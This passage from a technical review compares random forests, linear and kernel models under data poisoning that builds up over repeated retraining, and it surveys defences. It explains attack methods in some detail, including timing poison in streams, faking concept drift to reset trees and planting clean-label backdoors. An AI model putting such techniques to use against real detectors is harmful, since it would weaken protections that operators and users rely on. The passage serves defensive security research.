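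The early rounds showed little of the later damage. On NSL-KDD, logistic regression became more accurate during the first five rounds. On Kyoto 2006+, the linear SVM lost 6 points in the first five rounds, 17 in the next five and 23 in the last five. A feedback loop would make losses accelerate, but the amount of poison was also growing. Li and colleagues did not test the same total amount in a single batch, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

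### How much poison did the attack use?

Li and colleagues set the poisoning ratio to 0.07 but define it in two ways, as the number of poisoned points relative to either all training data or only normal training data. They also don't make clear whether the ratio limits the whole attack or each round. NSL-KDD and KDDCUP99 each had 6,472 training points, 2,000 of them normal, so these readings give very different poison budgets.

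| What the 7% limits | Final poison share if 7% of all data (%) | Final poison share if 7% of normal data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Each round, relative to the original set | 51.2 | 24.5 |
| Each round, relative to the growing set | 63.8 | 35.2 |

The published algorithm generates a new batch from the current training set in every round, so the last row describes it best. In that case, between a third and two thirds of the final training data would be poison. Even at the lower figure, almost two thirds of the points labelled normal would have come from the attacker.

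If so, the study shows that a modest dose per round can eventually overwhelm a model if the poison is never removed, but not that a small total budget does this much damage. A forest might also have lost a lot of accuracy with that much poison, but the experiments included no forest or single tree.

### Models that learn as data arrives

Li and colleagues retrained each model from stored data. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) describes updating the existing model with new labels as another common method for malware detectors.

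Logistic regression can take one step after each new example:

w ← w − η(∇ℓ + λw).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss, λ sets the penalty on large weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The penalty shrinks the old weights at every step. If it shrinks them by 1% each time, an example's direct contribution falls to 37% of its original size after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. This reduces the influence of old poisoned examples, but also that of the old clean examples that would outweigh new poison.

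The attacker can exploit the order of the examples. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) tested this on linear classifiers with four datasets, including spam and handwritten digits. Their attacker knows the entire stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples, but must keep every feature between −1 and 1.

On the spam and image data, attacks designed for a stream did more damage than label flipping or randomly placing poisoned points that were designed for ordinary batch training. The best positions for poisoned points depended on the learning rate and on when the attacker needed the model to fail.

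| Learning rate | Attacker wants the final model to fail | Attacker wants errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or falling slowly (as 1/√t) | Alter examples near the end | Alter examples near the start, or spread them out |
| Falling quickly (as 1/t) | Alter examples near the start | Alter examples near the start |

For an attacker who wanted errors throughout, the most effective method overall was to alter a block of examples at the start and then more at regular intervals. Wang and Chaudhuri call this "teach and reinforce". It closely resembles incremental poisoning, except that a real attacker would have to guess the clean data still to come.

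Models were most vulnerable when the learning rate fell quickly. Wang and Chaudhuri think this is because the model then depends heavily on a few early examples. They suggest averaging the weights over the second half of the stream, so that no single model depends on a few points, but they did not test this defence.

Damaging the final model was easier than causing errors throughout retraining. The easier attack still matters for spam filters, even though they are in use all the time, because a spammer planning one large campaign needs the filter to fail only on that day.

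Wang and Chaudhuri also cite a 2017 attack by Burkard and Lagesse on SVMs that learn from a stream. Its aim was to make the final model misclassify one chosen input.

### How a streaming forest takes in poison

An ordinary forest loses its poison when the operator drops the poisoned data and retrains. The adaptive random forest, which Gomes and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no stored training set to clean. It grows Hoeffding trees, in which each leaf collects statistics on arriving examples until it has enough evidence to split. The leaf splits when the best test beats the second-best by more than

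ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

In this formula, n is the number of examples the leaf has seen, δ is the accepted chance of error, and R is the range of the measure that scores the tests. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the required lead is 0.107 after 200 examples and 0.034 after 2,000.

The formula assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. An attacker who sends a burst of similar messages breaks that assumption and might cause a split that the clean data would not support. A basic Hoeffding tree never revises a split, so that split would remain until the forest replaced the tree.

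To make its trees differ, an adaptive random forest gives each new example a random weight in each tree, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6. The weight is zero with probability e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so a single poisoned example reaches almost every tree. In an ordinary forest, a tree's bootstrap sample misses a given point 37% of the time.

Grandvalet found that bagging limits the influence of outliers mainly by leaving them out of some samples. That protection nearly disappears here. The trees still differ, because the weights usually range from about 3 to 9 and each tree considers random subsets of the features. But the usual argument that clean trees outvote poisoned ones is even weaker than for an ordinary forest.

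### Can an attacker fake drift?

Each tree in an adaptive random forest has its own drift detector. When the detector gives a warning, the forest starts growing a new tree in the background. If the detector then confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one. This removes old poison along with everything the old tree learned from clean data.

Suppose a tree has learned from 100,000 examples and an attacker then sends 250 coordinated ones. The attacker's examples make up about 0.25% of the old tree's training data. If they trigger a replacement tree that has seen only 1,000 examples when it takes over, they may make up 25% of the new tree's training data.

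In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) tested attacks like this on 12 data streams. In one experiment they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. In another they inserted 10 to 100 fake "concepts", each a set of 250 examples with its own consistent pattern. They paired five existing drift detectors with a single decision tree that adapts to change.

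With 5% or 10% of labels changed, accuracy fell but was still acceptable. At higher rates it often approached random guessing. With the fake concepts, accuracy reportedly fell below random guessing eventually for all five detectors. The largest of these attacks used 25,000 examples in streams of 1 million to 9.6 million, so at most 2.5% of the data, sent in coherent groups, did more harm than a much larger number of random errors.

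Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector for this purpose, and it held up much better. It is a small neural network that learns the structure of recent data and reduces the influence of examples that do not fit. Their summary scores are hard to use because higher scores are worse according to the formula, but they describe them as better in the text, so their descriptions of accuracy are a safer guide.

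The experiments did not include a tree without a drift detector, so they do not show how much damage came from replacing good trees and how much from learning the fake examples. They also used one tree at a time. In a forest, some trees might keep what they learned from clean data while others start again. But the trees receive nearly the same examples, so a fake change could easily trigger many detectors at once.

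Many drift detectors monitor the model's errors. Gradual poisoning adds points whose labels match the current model's predictions, so these points cause no errors when they arrive. A forest with such detectors might therefore overreact to a sudden attack and miss a gradual one, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Drift detectors that choose the training data

Some malware systems also use a drift detector to decide which new files to learn from. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a system in which analysts inspect the files that differ most from the old training data (500 in most experiments). These files then go into the next training set with correct labels.

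The attacker plants a backdoor without changing any labels, as in the attacks by Severi and colleagues. This works only if the detector selects the harmless programs that carry the trigger.

This gives the attacker two conflicting requirements. The poisoned files must look unusual enough for the detector to select them, but the malware must look ordinary, or an analyst will inspect it. Yang and colleagues report that some attacks fool the classifier but work poorly against the drift detector. Selection may therefore slow an attacker down, but the study covers only one retraining and only neural network classifiers.

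### Multi-round tests that include a forest

Comparisons that include forests still tend to add all the poison at once. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a forest with gradient boosting, logistic regression and a neural network, but it appears to retrain each model only once on each poisoned dataset.

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) come closer to a multi-round comparison. They train malware detectors on Android apps from 2021 and update them every month from January 2022 to December 2024. The full dataset has 224,965 apps. The detectors include a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and two linear SVMs. Each month, a simulated analyst labels the 400 apps whose classifications are least certain.

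In one setting, the attacker alters every malware app from January 2022 onwards by adding pieces of code from harmless apps. At each step, the attacker picks the piece that most lowers the detector's malware score. The altered apps replace the originals in the monthly stream, so they can enter the training data.

This loop is realistic, but the analyst correctly labels the altered apps as malware. The attack is mainly meant to evade detection, and its effect on training is a by-product. It could still do harm in the same way as the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because malware packed with harmless code could make that code look suspicious and cause false alarms. But because the labels are correct, this setting cannot show how a forest performs when wrong labels build up over many rounds.

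### What locality suggests about a retrained forest

The way trees learn suggests that a forest would resist some kinds of slow poisoning well and others badly, but no multi-round experiment has confirmed this inference.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the attacker can add negative points only where the current model predicts negative. If the clean negatives lie between −2 and −0.02 and the clean positives between 0.02 and 2, a tree puts its threshold at 0, halfway between the nearest points of the two classes. Each time the attacker adds points just below the threshold, retraining moves it half of the remaining distance to the lowest clean positive, so it never passes 0.02. The same kind of attack moved the nearest-mean classifier's boundary to 0.30 in 15 rounds.

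The clean positives keep the tree's boundary from moving. A linear SVM with a large penalty on errors would behave the same way here because the classes do not overlap. The protection also depends on having clean examples near the boundary. In a space with hundreds of features, many regions contain none, so poison could spread through those regions over several rounds, and new malware that fell there would go undetected.

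Discarding old data can also remove the clean points that keep the boundary in place. The earlier training set had 20 correctly labelled examples of one narrow type of spam. Suppose these are the only examples in their leaf, and that each week users correctly label two more while an attacker adds three mislabelled copies.

- If the operator keeps everything, there are 20 + 2t correct labels and 3t wrong ones after t weeks. The wrong labels take the majority in week 21.
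- If the operator keeps only the latest week, the wrong labels win immediately, by three to two.

With 10,000 new messages a week, the poison budget is only 0.03% per round. A long memory delays the attack but does not stop it, because wrong labels arrive faster than correct ones in the region the attacker targets. The overall share of poison, which limits how far an attacker can move Kloft and Laskov's detector, hardly matters here.

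Keeping old data also delays recovery. If the attacker stops after 40 weeks, the filter that keeps everything has 120 wrong labels and 100 correct ones, and the correct labels regain the majority only after another 11 weeks. The filter that keeps only the latest week recovers at the next retraining.

The outcome changes if the current forest, rather than the users, supplies the labels. At first this helps the operator, because the forest labels the attacker's copies as spam. But if the attacker changes the region's prediction, perhaps by spreading poison from a neighbouring gap, the forest will label the genuine spam there as legitimate too. Each retraining then adds more wrong labels, even after the attacker has stopped.

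## Which classifier suits a stream that attackers can write to?

A random forest is a sensible default when the operator retrains from stored data and wrong labels are scattered. A strongly regularised linear or kernel model with capped features can do as well on text, on well-separated classes, or where the model has to learn from each example as it arrives. Neither classifier is enough against an attacker who supplies most of the training data for one kind of input or plants a backdoor. In those cases, the operator has to restrict who can influence the model and check every update.

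### What to find out about the stream

An operator should start from the attacker's goal, because overall accuracy reveals little about targeted attacks. NIST calls these "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

The attacker's share of the whole stream can be misleading too. In the earlier example, three mislabelled copies a week among 10,000 messages were enough, because users correctly labelled only two messages of that type. An operator should list the kinds of input an attacker would care about and count how many correct labels each kind receives per round. If trusted analysts label everything, attackers control only the features, so label-flipping tests are a poor measure of the real risk, which comes from dictionary attacks and clean-label backdoors.

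Operators may also overestimate how fast their data changes. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) sorted HuffPost headlines into 41 news categories with a linear classifier, which they retrained every month and tested on the following month. Overall accuracy was 54.1% when they trained on only the latest month and 53.2% when they trained on the latest twelve. But with twelve months of data, accuracy on world news fell from 59.0% to 25.6%, while accuracy on travel rose from 52.3% to 62.3%. An operator can run the same comparison for each important kind of input before discarding old data, which may include clean examples that keep the decision boundary from shifting. The comparison needs trusted data, since attackers can fake drift.

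### When a forest is a sensible default

The case for a forest is strongest when the data are tables of mixed measurements, such as network traffic records, and the labelling is careless or the attackers are unsophisticated. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* tests this on three traffic datasets from internet-connected devices. Label flipping lowered accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a neural network lost the most, while the forest and gradient boosting lost less, though still a noticeable amount. When the experimenters injected outliers, the two tree ensembles stayed accurate on two of the datasets, and logistic regression dropped sharply on the third.

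The forest was also much more accurate than logistic regression on clean data from that third dataset (99.3% against 83.9%), so choosing it did not mean giving up accuracy there. But its F1 was only 74.2%, which suggests that it handled some of the rarer attack types badly even without poison.

These results agree with the random-flip tests in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, and both are limited to a single poisoned batch. Timber, the attack designed for trees, did far more damage than random flips. An operator who expects some deliberate label flipping can raise the minimum leaf size and give each tree fewer training points. Both changes lose some accuracy on clean data, and neither protects a region where most labels are wrong.

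### When a linear or kernel model is competitive

On the AG News stories, logistic regression lost more accuracy than the forest but still finished ahead because it had started far ahead. The same may often be true of text filters with thousands of word features. A linear model is a reasonable choice for these filters if the classes are well separated, the operator sets the caps on feature values from trusted data, and regularisation is strong. On overlapping data such as the Enron emails, capping features would not be enough against a designed attack.

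A kernel model can be very robust with the right settings. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) trained a one-class Gaussian SVM, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else. They trained it on 20,000 normal web packets, each described by how often the 256 possible byte values occurred in it. The attacker added harmless packets with the same byte frequencies as planned intrusions, for example by shuffling an intrusion's bytes so that it no longer worked.

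With γ = 0.01, the detector performed almost as well as before until poison exceeded 30% of the training data. With γ = 0.5, it performed slightly better on clean data but fell behind the γ = 0.01 detector at about 1% poison. Tuning only for clean performance would have selected the more fragile setting, as in the backdoor experiments by Cinà and colleagues. The experiment did not include a random forest.

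The required update speed can also determine the choice of classifier. If the operator needs updates within minutes, a capped and regularised linear model is easier to analyse than an adaptive random forest, which may replace good trees when an attacker fakes drift.

A system can use more than one classifier. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that Gmail's spam filter combined a large linear classifier with a deep learning classifier, a reputation system and other components.

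### When neither is enough

Concentrated poisoning works against very different kinds of model. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, tested a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier on traffic from seven families of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Their attacker takes malicious traffic records, slightly increases the duration and the amount of data, labels them harmless and inserts them into the training database. After retraining, all three models detected far fewer of these records. The experimenters measured detection on the poisoned records themselves, so a model that had only memorised the false labels would also miss them. Memorisation is nearly enough, however, for an attacker who plans to send almost identical traffic.

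Industrial plants face a slower version of the problem. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks on a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when its reconstruction is poor. The operator retrains it only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker, who knows the model, falsifies one sensor in small steps until the planned attack looks normal. In a simulated chemical plant, each of four attacks took between 4 and 11 poisoned sequences. The retrained detector raised no alarm during three of the attacks, and during the fourth it raised one only just before the plant shut down.

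Kravchik and colleagues had some success running two detectors in parallel, one using 2 consecutive readings and the other 22, where either could raise the alarm. On artificial data, a moderate attack needed 3 or 5 poisoned sequences against a single detector and 12 against the pair. A larger attack needed 5 or 8 against a single detector and 62 against the pair. Poison that works on one detector may not work on the other because they process the signal differently. A forest and a linear model might complement each other in the same way, though these experiments did not test that.

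### Splitting the data by account

Partitioning the training data gives a guarantee that does not depend on how clever the attacker is. Suppose an ensemble of 101 models learns from events such as logins or user reports, and an attacker sends 250 poisoned events from 5 accounts. The number of models those events reach depends on how the operator assigns events to models.

| Assignment | Models that receive poison | Lead that makes an answer safe |
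|---|---|---|
| Event by event, attacker can predict the assignment | Up to 101 | None |
| Event by event, at random | About 93 on average | None |
| All of an account's events to one model | At most 5 | More than 10 votes |

Each changed vote shrinks the lead by at most two, so five poisoned models can reduce it by at most ten. A vote of 56 to 45 becomes 51 to 50 at worst, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but a vote of 55 to 46 could become 50 to 51 in the attacker's favor.

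Having each account always feed the same model helps against incremental poisoning because the limit on poisoned models does not grow with time. Five accounts can poison at most 5 models, whether they send 250 events in one week or 50,000 over three years. Levine and Feizi's vote-margin guarantee counts individual poisoned points, so a patient attacker eventually exceeds it.

The models must not share anything the attacker can influence. If the operator computes the feature scaling from all the data, or uses the ensemble's own predictions as labels, 5 accounts can affect all 101 models. The operator also has to group events by whoever can corrupt them. In a spam filter, that may be the sender if attackers write the messages, or the person who reports them if attackers supply false labels.

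Partitioning the data leaves each model with less to learn from. With 100,000 events, 101 models get about 990 each, and one very active account can dominate its model. If a model needs 2,000 events to learn the task, 100,000 events support only about 50 models, by the estimate in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The operator also has to store every model and run all of them for each prediction. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that partitioning can require thousands of models.

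The guarantee can also fail at poisoning levels where known attacks do limited damage, so a failed guarantee is only weak evidence that a classifier will fail in practice. Suya and colleagues report that a partitioning method, which trained one model on each of 1,200 parts of the data, could not prove a single MNIST prediction safe against 1% poison (600 images, enough to reach half of the models). The best attack they knew of used 3% poison and lowered an ordinary neural network's accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%.

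Attackers who can open many accounts are the larger problem. If 51 accounts each reach a different model, they can overturn even a unanimous vote. Assigning accounts to models with a secret key helps a little. The attacker then can't choose account names that lead to different models, and needs about 71 accounts on average to reach 51 models. But accounts are cheap. Bursztein describes active black markets in accounts and internet addresses, driven partly by the limits companies place on each one. Grouping by something more expensive, such as a verified business or a payment card, would make the guarantee more useful.

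### Splitting the data by time

Wang and Feizi propose dividing the data by date instead, because even an attacker who poses as thousands of users cannot add data to past months. Their method trains one model per month and classifies by a vote of the latest models. An attack that began three months ago can have poisoned at most three of them, no matter how many events the attacker sent.

With 24 monthly models, the method proved a sizeable share of the headline predictions safe against attacks that had started within the previous 8 to 11 months. Each month requires only one new model, so the amount of training hardly increases. Each model should use a short period of data, because if every model trained on the latest twelve months, one month of poison would reach twelve of the 24.

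Even a unanimous vote of 24 monthly models is not guaranteed to withstand an attack that lasts more than a year. Splitting the training data by time therefore suits sudden floods from many accounts, while splitting it by account suits long campaigns from a few. An attacker who controls many accounts and keeps up the attack for long enough can defeat either method.

### Combining a fast and a slow learner

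A related defence for models that learn as data arrives was presented at ESANN, a European conference on neural networks, in 2019. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, ran two logistic regressions side by side, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001. The fast one adapts quickly to real changes and to poison, and the slow one reacts little to either. Their combined output is

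f(x) = λ·f_fast(x) + (1 − λ)·f_slow(x).

After each update, the system adjusts λ to reduce the loss on 200 clean validation images. It keeps λ between 0.08 and 0.92 so that it can still respond when conditions change.

In normal operation, λ, the weight on the fast model, was 0.92. It gradually fell to 0.08 when the attacker began supplying designed poison at a 17% concentration, and returned to 0.92 after the attack, once the fast model had recovered. If the poisoned fast model gives a spam message a spam probability of 0.1 and the slow model gives it 0.9, the combined probability is 0.16 when λ is 0.92 and 0.84 when λ is 0.08. The fall in λ therefore lets the filter catch the message again.

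Collinge and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which rejects a training example if the current model gives its label a probability below 0.1. An attack with 10% poison raised the error it targeted, confusing 6s with 9s, from 12% to 25%. The rule cancelled this increase and did not lower accuracy when there was no attack.

Both tests used MNIST digits and short bursts of poison. The rejection rule would do little against the boiling frog attack, in which each point is consistent with the current model. Collinge and colleagues expect the rule to push attackers towards subtler and more persistent methods. The combination is similarly weak because a long enough campaign will shift the slow model too. It also depends on the clean validation images, and if these no longer resemble the current data, λ may favour the slow model when the stream has really changed.

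### A test to run before deployment

Published comparisons can narrow the choice, but results vary so much between datasets that an operator should test the candidates on past data from the stream itself. Biggio, Fumera and Roli recommend defining the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities first, and keeping the data in chronological order. Wang and Feizi's protocol adds monthly updates. The following test is based on both.

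1. Sort the past data by date. Use the first half to train the initial models and replay the rest in rounds, testing each model on data that arrives after its training data.
2. Decide what the attacker can change, and set a poison budget per round and in total.
3. Run each candidate without poison, with random label flips, and with a model-specific attack that the attacker recalculates in every round.
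4. Stop the attack partway through and keep retraining.
5. In every round, record accuracy on clean data, errors on the attacker's targets, and how many rounds the targets take to recover after the attack.

A fair comparison gives attackers the same powers against every classifier, as well as the same budget. Testing a forest against 100 label flips and a linear model against 100 designed points would put the linear model at a disadvantage. Every classifier should face label flips in one test and inserted points in the next, within the same limits. The attacker should also know about any filter or partitioning the operator plans to use. There is less research on attacking forests, so a forest's good result may partly reflect a weak attack.

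Testing three candidates under three conditions for 24 rounds requires 216 training runs, and repeating the test with different random seeds requires several times as many. Searching for poison may take far longer than the training runs, especially with Timber, so the operator of a large filter would have to run the attack on a sample.

There may be no single best classifier. Suppose model A has an error rate of 3% normally and 15% under attack, while model B's rates are 5% and 8%. Model A makes fewer errors overall as long as attacks affect less than about 22% of rounds. But attackers are likely to return if an attack works, so the past frequency of attacks may not predict their future frequency well. If missing one targeted intrusion would do serious harm, the error rate on targeted intrusions should matter more than either model's average error rate.

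### Safeguards for any model

Bursztein says spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. He recommends limiting how much each user or internet address can contribute, or giving repeated reports less and less weight. With a limit of 10 events per account per week, the 5 accounts in the partitioning example could send 50 events a week instead of 250.

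He also advises testing each new model before launch on a "golden" dataset of known attacks and normal content. Attackers must not be able to write to this set, and it needs enough examples of every likely target. At an error rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 examples, which is too large to reveal a small weekly decline, and about 0.2 points with 10,000.

Even a large trusted set can miss a backdoor if it doesn't contain the trigger. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) poisoned the store of old examples that a neural network reuses at every update. The backdoor worked on 95% to 100% of traffic with the trigger, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%. Flipping labels in the same store was much easier to notice because accuracy fell to 0.5%.

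Comparing a new model with the previous one can reveal changes that a test set misses. An operator can run both on the same live traffic, with only the old model making real decisions, and inspect the inputs on which they disagree. But a slow attacker can stay below any weekly limit on disagreement. If each model differs from the last on 1% of traffic, the difference could reach 15% after 15 weeks. The operator should therefore also compare every new model with an older, frozen one. Legitimate changes in the stream also add up, so a person has to examine a sample of the disagreements.

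*Data Contamination Defense Method for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection Systems* automates part of this check. Its method measures how poorly new examples fit the original model, then tests the updated model on old examples near the edge of what the original accepted. Across five intrusion detectors, the method improved the detection of poisoned examples by 12.5% over earlier methods.

Stored data needs protection too. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and its American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners call for fresh checks whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. They recommend recording where each item came from in a signed database that allows additions but no silent changes, and stopping the training run if the signature check fails. This would expose an intruder who edits the database, as in the attack by Apruzzese and colleagues, but would not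 stop a spammer whose messages enter through the normal route with valid records.

If an attack succeeds, the operator can return to an earlier model, but the next retraining will bring the damage back unless the poisoned data is removed first. The right version to restore may be months old, because gradual poisoning starts long before anyone notices it. Records of source and date let the operator remove everything a suspicious account contributed and rebuild the model from the remaining data. To do this for a model updated in place, the operator needs to keep past examples or regular snapshots, even though the learning method needs neither.
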